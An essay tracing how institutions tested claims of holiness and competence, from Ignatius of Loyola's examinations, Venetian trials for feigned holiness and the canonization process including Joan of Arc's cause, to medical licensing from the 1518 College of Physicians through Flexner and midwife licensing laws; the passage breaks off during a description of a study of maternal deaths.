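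The vicar, Figueroa, held Ignatius until the women came back so that he could compare their account with Ignatius's. The test was sound because the women could not adjust their story to what Ignatius said in prison. They returned when he had been there forty-two days. Figueroa released him on condition that he dress like other students and not preach on the faith until he had studied for four more years.

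Ignatius moved to Salamanca, where his Dominican confessor invited him to dinner and warned him to expect questions. One of the friars said that people could speak about virtue and vice only through learning or the Holy Ghost. Ignatius admitted he had little learning, so the friar asked what the Holy Ghost had taught him. The question was a trap, because claiming divine instruction would have been grounds for suspicion. He refused to say more except to someone with the authority to ask. The friars kept him for three days, and then he went to prison, chained to a companion.

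Ignatius gave up all his papers, including the Exercises, and a panel of judges and professors questioned him about them, the Trinity, the Eucharist and a point of canon law. While he was in prison, the other inmates escaped, but he and his companions stayed. By his account, this turned opinion in their favour. Staying was better evidence of his character than his answers on the Trinity, although he knew that his case was attracting attention. He is also the only witness to much of this story.

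On the twenty-second day, the judges found nothing wrong with his life or teaching. They let him go on speaking about religion but, treating him as honest but unqualified, forbade him to explain the difference between mortal sins (those that cut a person off from God) and venial sins (those that do not) until he had studied for four more years. This directly affected the Exercises, because a director needs that distinction to tell whether someone is going from one mortal sin to another, which determines how the director should interpret that person's feelings. Ignatius obeyed while he remained in Salamanca, then left to study in Paris.

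The Exercises received a friendlier examination twenty years later. Francis Borgia, the duke of Gandia, asked Pope Paul III to have them examined and, if they proved worthy, to approve them. Three officials in Rome read two Latin translations. They were the pope's vicar, the pope's theologian (the Master of the Sacred Palace), and a cardinal who was also an inquisitor. Each wrote a few sentences of praise and raised no objections. Paul approved the book on 31 July 1548. His reasons included Borgia's report of its good effects in Barcelona, Valencia and Gandia, and the achievements of the Jesuits, whose order he had confirmed. The examiners could check that the text contained no heresy, but for evidence that the method worked, the pope relied largely on people who already admired it.

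### The Venetian trials

By the seventeenth century the Roman Inquisition was prosecuting people for *affettata santità*, or feigned holiness, when they openly said the sort of thing Ignatius had refused to say at Salamanca. *La agency delle res sacrae in un caso di affettata santità* (Barzan, 2025) dates the charge's first appearance in the tribunals to the 1590s and its regular use to the 1630s. The Church was revising its idea of a saint in the same period. Visions and ecstasies had helped make Bridget of Sweden and Catherine of Siena famous, but officials now gave more weight to long practice of humility, charity and endurance. Pope Urban VIII also restricted the veneration of people the Church had not canonized. Inquisitors hoped to act against a false saint early enough to prevent a popular cult after her death.

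*Aspiring Saints* (2001), by the historian Anne Jacobson Schutte, traces nine women and seven men whom Venetian authorities investigated between 1618 and 1750. Most stood trial. In her account, the women came from outside the elite and generally claimed visions and messages from heaven. The men were usually clergy who had responded to these women and claimed no supernatural experience of their own.

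According to Stutz's *Objects of Embodiment* (2024), inquisitors looked for claims to have revelations, bear the wounds of Christ or live on communion bread alone, and for conduct that did not suit a saint. They could test some of this by ordinary means. In *Heavenly Supper*, Tomizza describes Maria Janis, a peasant who said she had taken no food but communion for five years. A woman in Venice saw something that troubled her and mentioned it in confession, and the authorities arrested Janis and the priest who had encouraged her.

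A vision was much harder to test. Schutte concludes, in Stutz's summary, that judges did not believe God gave revelations to "little people", least of all to "little women", and so presumed the accused guilty. No testimony can persuade a judge who gives a claim no chance of being true.

Cecilia Ferrazzi's trial, the main subject of Stutz's study, was among the largest. Ferrazzi was a box-maker's daughter who had failed to become a nun and instead ran refuges in Venice for girls at risk of prostitution. She had as many as 300 in her care at one time. An inquisitor questioned her in 1637 about apparent wounds of Christ. Two women with grievances against her denounced her in 1664. One wanted Ferrazzi to hand over girls from the accuser's family, and the other ran a competing charity.

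The tribunal did not rely on them. It questioned about 300 witnesses over fifteen months, and the inquisitor asked many of them the same questions and noted where individuals contradicted themselves. He asked about Ferrazzi's silk clothes, her possessions, reports that she had heard the girls' confessions as if she were a priest, and two portraits of her that she had arranged to have turned into pictures of saints. She asked to tell her own story and dictated it to a friar in about six hours. In 1665 the court still found her "lightly suspect" of heresy, sentenced her to seven years in prison, and forbade her to keep girls again or to speak of favours from God. Well-connected supporters helped get her moved to house arrest in Padua and released in 1669.

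Schutte found that most of the accused had not consciously tried to deceive anyone, although the name of the charge implied deliberate fraud. She thinks Ferrazzi worked harder than the others at appearing holy, and modelled her story on the saints' lives she had heard read aloud as a child. But Schutte doesn't think Ferrazzi's accounts of miracles were calculated lies, because a woman brought up on such stories could sincerely see her own life in the same way. The tribunal searched thoroughly for contradictions and hidden silk, but finding them would not show whether Ferrazzi believed in her visions.

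Ignatius's remedy for deception was disclosure to a wise confessor. This works only if the confessor has nothing to gain from believing, and a priest with a living saint among his penitents had a great deal to gain. Barzan studies one such priest, the friar Giacomo Ladicosa, who heard the confessions of a poor widow named Maria Bon Erizzo. She said that the Virgin and Saint Francis of Paola appeared to her and gave her sacred objects. Ladicosa vouched for the objects and threatened her sister Marina with damnation for doubting. When a brass crucifix appeared to bleed, Marina suspected that Maria had tampered with it overnight, but Ladicosa proclaimed a miracle. He also gave blessings at Mass with a small stone that Marina had found in a chest in her own home. Maria said that voices had told her in prayer that it was a piece of the column at which Roman soldiers flogged Jesus. An expert called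 in by the tribunal identified it as German malachite.

Ladicosa also made women who came to him for confession undress, then beat them, and used Maria's visions to justify the beatings. The tribunal tried him for feigned holiness and for solicitation, the sexual abuse of confession. It sentenced him to ten years in prison and permanently banned him from priestly work. Maria renounced her claims, never went to prison and became a lay sister in a religious community. The difference in punishment fits Schutte's finding that judges were harsher on the men because they "should have known better", but part of Ladicosa's sentence was for solicitation. The two admissions of guilt do not prove conscious fraud, since an accused person who admitted guilt early could expect a much lighter punishment than one who held out.

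Some confessors kept promoting visionaries after their conviction. In *Uma vida para Maria de Jesus*, Pacheco describes the Portuguese friar Masseu, whom inquisitors prosecuted for publicising the visions of a woman they had already convicted of fraud. Instead of answering their questions, he gave them notebooks for a biography meant to prove her virtues.

The case against Ladicosa began because Marina went to a different confessor, who obliged her to report what she knew. Since 1622 the Church had required confessors to refuse absolution to a woman whom a priest had solicited unless she reported him, although a noblewoman could obtain an exemption to protect her honour. Confession had kept Ladicosa's conduct secret, but a woman who changed confessors might reveal it to a priest who had no reason to protect Ladicosa.

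## Canonization as a trial, 1234 to 1917

Inquisitors could punish someone for posing as a saint, but by then only the pope could declare a person to be one. In the early Church, Christians visited the tombs of martyrs, people killed for their faith, and the local bishop instead recognised a saint by moving the body to an altar or a new church. *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015) traces how Rome turned this custom into something close to a lawsuit.

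Bishops worried about false saints from early on. In 419 a council at Carthage told them to demolish any martyr's shrine that held no body or proven relics, unless this would cause a riot, and to reject relics found through dreams. From the fourth century Christians also venerated confessors, holy people who had died naturally. Martyrdom was a public event with witnesses, but to approve a confessor a bishop had to judge a whole life.

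Some bishops asked the pope to add his authority, and in 993 John XV issued the first recorded papal canonization, of Ulrich of Augsburg. A pope could be stricter than a bishop whose own town wanted the saint. In 1088 Urban II refused to canonize a Breton abbot without eyewitnesses to his miracles. But other bishops kept declaring saints without papal approval, as the archbishop of Rouen did in 1153.

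The law that ended this practice came from a letter Alexander III wrote in 1171 to Knut Eriksson, the king of Sweden, complaining that some Swedes were venerating a man who had died in a drunken brawl. In the story Gray repeats, the man was running a monastery in the abbot's absence, tried to stab two monks after dinner, and died when they clubbed him. Alexander told the Swedes that even if the man worked many miracles, they could not publicly venerate him as a saint without the authority of the Roman Church. Gray thinks Alexander was giving pastoral advice, since the same letter also deals with marriage and tithes. But in 1234 Gregory IX put this passage into the Decretals, his official collection of Church law, which made it a rule for everyone.

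### Someone to argue the other side

By then popes were sending examiners to question witnesses under oath. A 1233 inquiry into Hildegard of Bingen is the first on record for which Rome required prepared questions. Gray also traces the beginnings of the *contradictorium*, in which two opposing parties argue before an impartial judge, to the thirteenth century. But for a long time nobody held a permanent post as the opposing party.

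Ordinary Church courts had already struggled to find accusers. Canon law required an accuser separate from the judge, and an accuser who failed to prove a crime could suffer the penalty for that crime, so many people kept quiet. In 1198 and 1199 Innocent III allowed judges to open a case themselves when public rumour of an offence was strong enough. The courts reached more offenders this way, but judges now did much of the accuser's work. Church courts later gave that work to an official called the *promotor fiscalis*, who was common by the fourteenth century. A promoter of this kind prosecuted Joan of Arc at Rouen.

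A candidate for canonization had devoted supporters but no accuser, because the people who had disliked him were usually dead or had nothing to gain by saying so.

The devil's advocate, or promoter of the faith, was a standing official whose duty was to argue against every candidate for sainthood. Gray, following the historian Giovanni Papa, finds that the first stable promoter was Antonio Cerri, whom Urban VIII appointed on 2 January 1631. Before then, individual officials could oppose a particular candidate, and the office developed out of the *promotor fiscalis*. Encyclopedias often date the office to 1587, but it cannot have been a permanent post in the Congregation of Rites, the committee of cardinals that examined causes, until Sixtus V founded the Congregation in 1588.

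### Urban VIII, Lambertini and the Code

In decrees of 1625 and 1634, Urban VIII also forbade public veneration of anyone the pope had not yet beatified or canonized. A postulator had to prove that the candidate's admirers had obeyed the ban. The main exception was for people who had died before 1534 and had long been venerated, according to *La canonisation de Jeanne d'Arc* (Renoux, 2024).

The decrees made it harder for supporters to present Rome with an accomplished fact, such as the one Gerson had faced at Constance in Bridget of Sweden's case. But they also gave petitioners the awkward task of showing that the public thought the candidate a saint and that nobody had treated the candidate as one in church.

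Another rule, which the 1917 Code of Canon Law kept, delayed the formal debate on virtues until fifty years after the candidate's death, unless the pope granted a dispensation. The Congregation could authorise an early inquiry to record the testimony of elderly eyewitnesses before they died.

Prospero Lambertini, who served as promoter of the faith for twenty years, described the procedure in a treatise that he published in the 1730s and that officials used for the next two centuries. He became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740 and had to decide whether a cause could succeed when no eyewitnesses were left. Jeanne de Chantal, who founded an order of nuns, had died in 1641, and her supporters had waited more than seventy years to open her cause. In 1737 the promoter of the day argued that the lack of eyewitnesses should stop it, and his superiors overruled him. In 1741 Lambertini ruled that a cause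 could rest on hearsay if writings from the candidate's own time supported it, but that beatification would then require four miracles instead of two. He reasoned that the extra miracles, as testimony from God, would make up for what the human testimony lacked.

A confessor had to have practised seven virtues to a heroic degree: faith, hope, charity, justice, prudence, fortitude and temperance. Heroic temperance, for example, meant checking disordered desires promptly and easily, for love of God. The 1917 Code, which codified the accumulated rules, required full proof from witnesses and documents. Papa, quoted by Gray, describes the aim as finding candidates without even a small stain or "the slightest uncertainty".

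### The stages of a cause

Under the mature rules, a confessor's cause went through these stages:

1. The petitioners appoint a postulator, who asks the local bishop to open the diocesan inquiries. The bishop's court questions witnesses about the candidate's reputation for holiness and miracles, checks that nobody has broken Urban's rule, and collects the candidate's writings.
2. The court sends its records to Rome, where theologians read the writings. The cause goes no further if they find anything contrary to faith or morals.
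3. An advocate, a lawyer acting for the petitioners, prints a summary of the evidence. The promoter of the faith writes his objections and the advocate answers them. The cardinals receive the whole file forty days before they meet. If they vote in favour and the pope agrees, he formally introduces the cause.
4. Bishops hold new inquiries, called apostolic because they now act as the pope's delegates. The promoter drafts the questions for the witnesses. One inquiry covers the candidate's general reputation. Another covers particular virtues and miracles, and has to finish within eighteen months.
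5. Judges of the Rota, a papal court, vote on whether the inquiries followed the rules.
6. The Congregation debates the virtues at three meetings, with fresh objections and replies for each. A majority of the consultors, the theologians who advise the cardinals, must agree that the advocate has answered the promoter before the next meeting can take place. The pope presides at the last one.
7. The Congregation debates the miracles separately, again at three meetings. Two physicians give opinions, one for the postulator and one for the Congregation. Beatification takes two miracles if eyewitnesses have proved the virtues at both the diocesan and the apostolic inquiries, three if they testified only at the diocesan ones, and four if the case rests on hearsay.
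8. At a further meeting the Congregation votes on whether it is safe to proceed, and the pope beatifies the candidate. Canonization takes two more miracles, which must happen after the beatification.

A cause could fail because of a heretical letter, an illegal shrine, a badly run inquiry, an objection the advocate could not answer, or a shortage of miracles. It could also stop when the petitioners ran out of money or interest. The promoter could delay a cause but had no vote that could end it.

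The same cardinals and consultors voted throughout, so the many stages reduced the risk of a wrong acceptance less than independent tests should have. A judge who had missed a weakness in the evidence at one meeting might well miss it at the next, unless the promoter found a new way to bring it up. The Congregation also had only one promoter and one deputy to write the objections in every cause, and held as few as sixteen full meetings a year.

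### Joan of Arc's cause, 1869 to 1920

On 8 May 1869, Félix Dupanloup, the bishop of Orléans, asked Rome to canonize Joan of Arc. By custom the inquiry belonged to Rouen, where she died. But she had no grave there, and Orléans had honoured her almost without interruption for centuries. Renoux found that her cause was unusual, perhaps unique, in having two postulators, one appointed by the diocese and the other by the city.

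Everyone who had known Joan had been dead for some four hundred years, so the postulators printed a guide that told witnesses where to find the answer to each of thirty questions in the published histories. The Church normally discouraged or even forbade such help, to keep postulators from manipulating witnesses. Eleven people testified at the first inquiry, between 1874 and 1876. Most were local notables, such as judges and mayors, with no special knowledge of the fifteenth century. They had all read the same books, so their agreement proved very little.

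In 1885 the postulators strengthened the file by adding the records of Joan's 1431 condemnation and of her retrial, after two archivists had compared the printed edition with the manuscripts. The historian Henri Wallon, also a witness, had recommended these records decades earlier. The condemnation record was especially useful because Joan's enemies had made it, and Rome could read their questions and her answers in it.

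Agostino Caprara, the promoter of the faith, used it against her in 1892. He opened by comparing Joan with Christopher Columbus (Kelly 1996, *Joan of Arc's Last Trial*). The comparison was pointed because the Congregation had turned down a petition for Columbus in 1877, for lack of proof that he had married the mother of his son Ferdinand. Columbus's supporters had then collected petitions from nearly eight hundred bishops, without success.

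Caprara argued that earlier ages had praised Joan's patriotism, piety and gift of prophecy, but that nobody had credited her with heroic virtue until recently. He could cite Lambertini, whose treatise used Joan as an example of a person who might prophesy without being a saint. Caprara granted that slander had led to her execution, but argued that her greatness of soul "gave out" when she was imprisoned and questioned, and that serious faults then obscured whatever virtues she had shown. His evidence included her conviction as a relapsed heretic, her leap from her prison tower at Beaurevoir, and her statement that she would not tell the truth about her king.

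He also attacked how the bishop's court had gathered evidence. He wanted the cardinals to throw out Wallon's deposition because the court had taken it in Paris without the archbishop's permission. (Renoux, who worked from the Vatican's records, says Wallon gave it in Orléans.) He defended the Rouen prosecutor's seventy charges as a fair summary of Joan's own answers.

Hilary Alibrandi, the advocate, had a good reply to this last point. Joan could not have confessed to most of the seventy articles in her answers, because the prosecutor had drawn them from unproven accusations he collected before anyone questioned her. Kelly agrees with him. The cardinals voted in Joan's favour in January 1894, and Leo XIII introduced the cause on the 27th.

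Bishops then had to establish that nobody was venerating Joan. Orléans had honoured her as its liberator with an annual festival for centuries, but the Congregation accepted that this honour was civic, not religious. The inquiry into her virtues followed in 1897, hearing 42 witnesses in 122 sessions and producing a record of 1,741 pages. Several of the witnesses were historians this time, and the Congregation allowed one inquiry in place of two because these witnesses would only have repeated themselves in a second.

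Giovanni Battista Lugari, the new promoter, raised 95 points in 1901 about Joan's conduct of war, her leap, her relationship with her voices, her obedience to the Church and her recantation. The debate took three meetings, the last in November 1903. The advocates countered any suggestion that she had served one nation rather than God by quoting a witness who said that Joan regarded the English and the French as brothers in God. According to Kelly, the consultors found much merit in the promoters' charges, but the cardinals and Pius X gave her "a resounding acquittal". A majority of consultors had to be satisfied before each new meeting, so most of them presumably thought the charges were serious but had been answered.

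Under Lambertini's rule, a cause without eyewitnesses needed four miracles. Renoux mentions inquiries into only three healings, in the dioceses of Arras, Évreux and Orléans, so the pope presumably waived the fourth. Pius X approved the miracles in December 1908 and beatified Joan in April 1909. He allowed her veneration throughout France, although such permission usually covered only the diocese that had brought the cause.

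The two cures put forward for Joan's canonization were those of Thérèse Belin, who had tuberculosis, and Antonia Mirandelle, who had a deep ulcer on her foot. In 1913 Rome ordered a further inquiry into one of the cures. Belin recovered in August 1909 during a procession at Lourdes, where sick people go to ask the Virgin Mary for help, so her cure could be attributed to Mary rather than Joan. The bishop of Orléans was leading the procession as part of three days of prayer in Joan's honour. Belin died in 1918, the year before Benedict XV approved the miracle. He canonized Joan on 16 May 1920. His bull presented her as an example of obedience to God, for which she had suffered everything up to "a cruel and unjust death" (Holy See, 1920). Lugari and the judges at Rouen had both challenged her obedience, among other points.

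### How independent the opponent was

The petitioners could not choose the promoter, whom the pope appointed. They also bore the burden of proof. Cardinal Parocchi told the bishop of Orléans in 1897 that Rome was willing to believe Joan of Arc was a saint, "but you will have to prove it". Renoux attributes this burden to papal infallibility, which theologians thought applied to canonizations. Wrongly refusing a saint did the saint no harm in heaven, but a wrong acceptance would lead Catholics to pray to an unworthy person on the pope's authority.

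Opposing popular candidates does not seem to have damaged a promoter's career. Lambertini became pope, and Lugari became a cardinal two years after Joan's beatification. But the promoter and the judges served the same institution, which could want a particular saint. Relations between France and the papacy broke down while Joan's cause was under way, and every pope who signed one of her decrees used the occasion to address the French. In 1919 Benedict XV said he hoped she would become a link between France and the Church.

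Despite the motive for interference, Renoux found no trace of French political pressure on the Congregation or of any pope intervening in its work on Joan. The prefects, secretaries and promoters were all Italians with little interest in French quarrels, and they knew that any suspicion of a political deal would discredit the result. *The Maid of Orleans*, an article of 1904, even described Rome's reaction to Dupanloup as the "silent dread" of cautious old men faced with a bold gesture. The verdict suited the authority that convened the court, as it had at Poitiers and at Rouen, but Rome took half a century to reach it and made the petitioners answer the evidence against Joan.

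The gathering of evidence in France was weaker. Stanislas Touchet, who became bishop of Orléans in 1894, ran the apostolic inquiries there as the pope's delegate. He also campaigned for Joan's canonization as one of its chief petitioners, and he described the objections from Rome as a fight his side had to win.

The Jesuit historian Jean-Baptiste Ayroles had an even odder position, because he contributed to both the attack and the defence. Caprara relied heavily on his books in framing the objections of 1892. Ayroles was then the first witness at the inquiry of 1897, and when Lugari's objections arrived, he helped Touchet study them. Few people may have known the sources as well, but a mistake in his books could have passed through every stage unnoticed.

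A good promoter could at least expose how far a case depended on its sponsors. Alexandre Verde did this in the cause of Thérèse of Lisieux, a Carmelite nun who died in 1897 and became famous through her autobiography. *Fallait-il canoniser Thérèse de Lisieux ?*, by Langlois and Langlois, reports that in 1914 he denied that she could properly be a witness at her own trial. According to the archive of her convent, the Carmel de Lisieux, he also objected that many admirers had only read about her, and that the convent had published her manuscripts very quickly and promoted her with pictures and brochures. He added that, by her sisters' account, she had spoken on her deathbed of the relics they should collect, which suggested a lack of humility. These objections concerned the quality of the evidence, and nobody on the convent's side had a reason to raise them. Pius XI canonized her despite them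 in 1925.

Kelly points out that the format guaranteed disagreement and that promoters took much of their material from earlier trials. A cardinal reading Lugari's 95 points could not tell from their number or tone whether Lugari had any doubts about Joan, so he had to judge each point on its merits. This was more work but may have been fairer to her. Psychologists have since tested whether assigned dissent is as useful as sincere dissent. In 1983, the Church dropped the duty to oppose every cause.

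### The advantage of religious orders

The petitioners paid the costs of a cause, which could be very large. Joan's cause required twelve inquiries in France, with some 280 sessions in Orléans alone. Notaries filled 7,500 pages, and the parties in Rome exchanged about thirty printed volumes, many of them hundreds of pages long. Renoux regards this as normal for the period. Few families could have sustained such an effort for fifty years, but a religious order could. The Franciscans, Dominicans and Jesuits had money, archives, and new members to continue the work when older ones died. They also appointed permanent postulators who knew the Congregation's habits.

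If 80% of the men beatified as confessors in some period belonged to religious orders, this could be because sponsorship helped them succeed, or because most of the men who met the Church's idea of holiness were friars and monks. The answer depends on what share of deserving men belonged to orders, which nobody knows. If that share was also 80%, members had no advantage. If it was 50%, a deserving member was four times as likely to succeed as a deserving outsider, and if it was 20%, sixteen times as likely.

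Any lead the orders had probably came partly from who joined them. Men who wanted above all to lead a holy life often joined an order, and its vows of poverty, chastity and obedience gave them daily practice in the virtues the Congregation looked for. Their companions also watched them closely and wrote down what they saw. A married baker might have been just as patient and charitable, but little evidence of it would remain fifty years later. Parish priests would make a fairer comparison, since they were also celibate clergy but had no order to take up their cause. Another test would be whether Jesuit causes stalled between 1773 and 1814, while the order was under papal suppression.

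Sponsors could increase the number of apparent miracles by publicizing their candidate. Suppose one seriously ill person in 10,000 recovers in a way that doctors cannot explain. If a religious order persuades 100,000 seriously ill people to pray to its candidate, about ten such recoveries will follow even if the candidate had nothing to do with them. A candidate known to only 1,000 seriously ill people will probably have none. Stricter medical standards would reduce both numbers, but the better-known candidate would still have an advantage.

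Joan's history is good evidence that sponsorship mattered, although her sponsors were a diocese and a city, not a religious order. Most of the evidence about her life had existed since 1456, and she was famous throughout. The records became easy to consult only when Jules Quicherat published them in the 1840s, which may explain part of the delay. But nobody opened a cause until a bishop of Orléans decided to, and it took two of his successors to finish it.

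## Physicians and midwives: how professional licensing began, 1518 to 1940

Physicians who examine other physicians may lose patients to anyone they pass, whereas the cardinals who judged Joan of Arc's cause for canonization had nothing to lose if it succeeded. Rulers and legislatures have still let physicians examine each other, mainly because few laymen can judge medical knowledge for themselves.

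### The College of Physicians and Dr Bonham

Henry VIII founded London's College of Physicians by charter in 1518, and Parliament later confirmed its powers. Nobody could practise medicine in London, or within seven miles of it, unless the College had admitted them. Anyone who did owed 100 shillings (£5) for every month they practised. Each year the College elected four censors to supervise the city's physicians and inspect their medicines. The censors could fine or imprison a physician for treating patients badly. An Act passed under Mary I required London's jailers to hold anyone the College sent them, without bail, until its president agreed to a release.

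Thomas Bonham, who had a medical degree from Cambridge, began practising in London in 1606. The censors examined him, decided that he had answered "ineptly and insufficiently", fined him £5 and told him to stop. He carried on, and told them they had no authority over university doctors. They put him in prison for seven days, and he sued for false imprisonment.

In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Edward Coke explained why he and two other judges of the Court of Common Pleas found for Bonham. They read the charter as allowing imprisonment only for bad practice, not for practising without permission. They reasoned that bodily punishment was fair for a physician who had harmed a patient's body, but that one who practised well without permission had hurt nobody. Coke also thought the monthly penalty was sensible, because a nobleman who fell ill while visiting London could send for his country physician,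 who knew his constitution, and the physician could stay two or three weeks without breaking the law.

The case is famous among lawyers for Coke's remark that the common law can sometimes override an Act of Parliament. He made it while objecting that the College's censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties". They issued the summons and passed sentence, and half of the forfeited money went to the College. The College therefore had a reason to refuse applicants, since a refusal kept out a competitor and brought in money if he practised anyway.

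None of this shows that the censors were wrong about Bonham. The court did not decide whether he knew any medicine, and its report contains only the College's description of his answers. The judges did hold that such a body should keep a written record of its proceedings, which a later court could check.

### Licence, protected title and certification

Parliament tried a different arrangement for the whole United Kingdom in the *Medical Act 1858*. Its stated purpose was to let people who needed medical help tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. A new General Council would publish a register every year. Anyone could register by showing a diploma from a listed college, medical society or university and paying a fee of up to £5, without being examined by the Council itself. People who had been practising in England since before August 1815 only had to sign a declaration and pay.

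One diploma was enough, so a weak candidate could look for the most lenient examiners. Parliament dealt with this through accreditation, the formal approval of the examiners. The Council could demand details of any college's courses and send someone to watch its examinations. If the standard was too low, the Council could complain to the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, which could stop that college's future diplomas from counting. But the examining bodies mostly supervised one another, because the colleges, societies and universities chose 17 of the Council's 24 members. The Crown named six, and the Council elected its own president.

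Under the Act, the Council dealt with a practitioner's character after registration. It could strike off anyone who had been convicted of a crime or whom the Council found guilty of "infamous Conduct in any professional Respect", but it could not strike anyone off for adopting an unorthodox theory of medicine. The Privy Council could also stop a college from making candidates adopt or renounce a particular theory. These rules gave practitioners with unpopular methods some protection from rivals who judged them.

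Under the Act, unregistered people could still treat patients, but they could not sue for unpaid fees, sign the medical certificates that other laws required, or hold medical posts in the armed forces, prisons, workhouses and many hospitals. Anyone who falsely used a title such as "physician" or "surgeon", or pretended to be on the register, faced a fine of up to £20. The money went to the Council, much as half of each fine had gone to the College, but an ordinary court now decided who was guilty.

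The law can give force to an examiner's verdict in three main ways, and people often call all of them licensing.

| Device | What a person without approval may not do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Practise the occupation at all | London physicians under the 1518 charter |
| Protected title | Use the title or claim to be registered | British physicians and surgeons from 1858 |
| Certification | Claim to hold the certificate | Dentists, whom the 1858 Act allowed the College of Surgeons to examine if they wished |

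A wrong refusal does the most damage under a licence, because the rejected practitioner loses the occupation and patients cannot choose that person. With a protected title or a certificate, patients can still choose someone the examiner rejected. But these weaker devices protect only patients who look for the credential and know what it means, so a register does little for a patient who cannot read or is unconscious.

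### Dent v. West Virginia

American states mostly chose the licence. Colonial authorities had adapted the practices of London's College, according to the Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024). But by the later nineteenth century medicine was largely unregulated, and some schools sold degrees. Illinois passed a licensing law in 1877 that other states copied. A year later its Board of Health estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 practitioners without degrees out of the state. In West Virginia the physician James Reeves campaigned for a strict law and then helped enforce it.

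West Virginia's law of 1882 made it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate. To get one, an applicant could present a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, swear to having practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881, or pass an examination by members of the State Board of Health.

A man named Dent had practised in the town of Newburg since 1876, which left him four or five years short of qualifying by the second route. He had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. Eclectics were a medical sect who relied heavily on herbal remedies. The law accepted graduates of any sect's colleges if the college was "reputable", and left the Board to define the word. The Board members for his district kept his diploma for some time, then returned it and said that the college didn't qualify. Dent continued to see patients, and a court fined him $50,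 the minimum.

Dent's lawyer argued that the state had taken Dent's property, an established practice, and had left him to prove his innocence to a board that could ignore the proof. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Stephen Field wrote that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge" a physician's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on a licence. A state could make its requirements as difficult as it liked, provided they were relevant to the occupation and people could meet them by reasonable study. The Court had earlier struck down rules that made priests and lawyers swear to their past loyalty in the Civil War, because such oaths had nothing to do with fitness for their work.

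Field noted that Dent had never asked for the examination, and that the state's courts could correct an unfair refusal. But the examiners might have been the same two Board members who had rejected his diploma. The ten-year route is harder to explain as protection for patients. It let a careless man who had practised since 1870 continue by swearing an affidavit, while a careful one who had started in 1876 with the wrong diploma had to pass a test. Exempting established practitioners makes a law easier to pass because they have less reason to fight it, but it also lets the incompetent ones keep practising.

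### Flexner and the medical schools

Once a licence required a diploma from an approved school, whoever rated the schools controlled entry to the profession. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main body representing physicians, set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, according to Harvard Medical School's *The Flexner Report*. The AMA then asked the Carnegie Foundation, an educational charity, to investigate medical schools, and the foundation hired the educator Abraham Flexner.

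Flexner (1910), in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, covered about 150 schools and judged them by their laboratories, hospital wards, income and entry requirements. In the introduction, the foundation's president, Henry Pritchett, wrote that the United States had four or five times as many physicians per person as Germany, many of them badly trained by schools run for profit. Nearly half the schools had incomes below $10,000 a year, too little to pay for modern laboratories. Pritchett wanted far fewer schools and fewer graduates. He also complained that Americans made "only the slightest inquiry" into a physician's training, which suggests that a protected title alone would have helped them little.

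Weak schools protested that an inspector could not judge them fairly in a short visit. Pritchett replied that a trained observer could quickly identify what mattered, and that further inquiry had always confirmed Flexner's conclusions. He also said that at least two independent observers supported every detail. One of them was the AMA, whose inspections had supplied the data for comparison. Its inspectors could confirm that a laboratory was missing, but its members, physicians already in practice, would gain from having fewer graduates. The University of Houston's *The Flexner Report* describes the AMA as hoping both to raise standards and to limit competition. State boards came to treat the AMA's school ratings as authoritative, and nearly half of the schools closed.

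The closures fell heavily on Black students, whom most other schools would not admit. Of the seven Black medical schools open in 1910, Flexner recommended keeping only Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville, and wrote that the other five were "in no position to make any contribution of value", as *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* reports. All five had closed by 1923. Part of his argument for training Black doctors was white people's safety. He warned that Black Americans with tuberculosis or hookworm could infect their white neighbours, in a passage that Washington University School of Medicine reproduces in *1910*.

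*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the five schools would have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more physicians by 2019 if all five had survived and grown until each graduated 100 students a year. Before they closed, the five had averaged about 30 graduates a year between them. Had they stayed open without growing, they would have produced only about 3,000 graduates by 2019, so roughly nine-tenths of even the lower estimate depends on the assumed growth. That assumption is generous but not absurd, since Howard and Meharry did grow to about that size.

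It is also doubtful how many of the closures Flexner caused. Campbell and colleagues list seven other Black schools that had closed or merged before he published anything. Enrolment had begun to fall by 1906, when medical schools started to require a four-year high school diploma, which segregation prevented many Black students from getting. *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* (2012) examines enrolment from 1901 to 1930 and concludes that the AMA, the state licensing boards and the shortage of schooling before medical school mattered more than the report. It also finds that Flexner was more lenient towards Howard and Meharry than towards comparable white schools.

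If that is right, licensing was more to blame for the closures. Boards were judging the school, so an excellent student with no other school to attend could not qualify. Wrongly refusing a school therefore keeps out every good physician it would have trained, not just one candidate. The effect on the profession is hard to separate from everything else that kept Black students out, but it did not correct itself. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) reports that Black men made up 2.7% of American physicians in 1940 and 2.6% in 2018.

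### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence that an early licence helped patients concerns midwives, who attended about half of American births in 1900. At the time, roughly 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract that attendants could carry on their hands. Physicians blamed midwives and proposed abolishing or licensing them.

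Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the fact that states acted at different times. Twenty-two states required midwives to hold a licence at some point in their period, 1900 to 1940, and 18 of these had death records from both before and after the law. The requirements varied a great deal:

- Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, with no examination.
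- In eight of the 18 states, including Mississippi, basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer could be enough.
- California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a midwifery school and an examination by the state's medical board. One Wisconsin paper had twelve questions, including how to tell whether a baby's position is normal.
- New York City required 20 supervised deliveries from 1907, and midwives had to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection at all times.

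The method compares the change in maternal deaths after a state passed its law with the change over the same years in states without a new law. If deaths fell by 10% in the states without a new law and by 17% in a state that passed one, the method would attribute roughly the extra seven percentage points to the law, provided deaths would otherwise have fallen at the same rate in both. Anderson and colleagues also adjusted for differences such as the number of physicians, physician licensing rules, women's right to vote, and deaths from typhoid and some forms of tuberculosis, which reflect water and milk quality.

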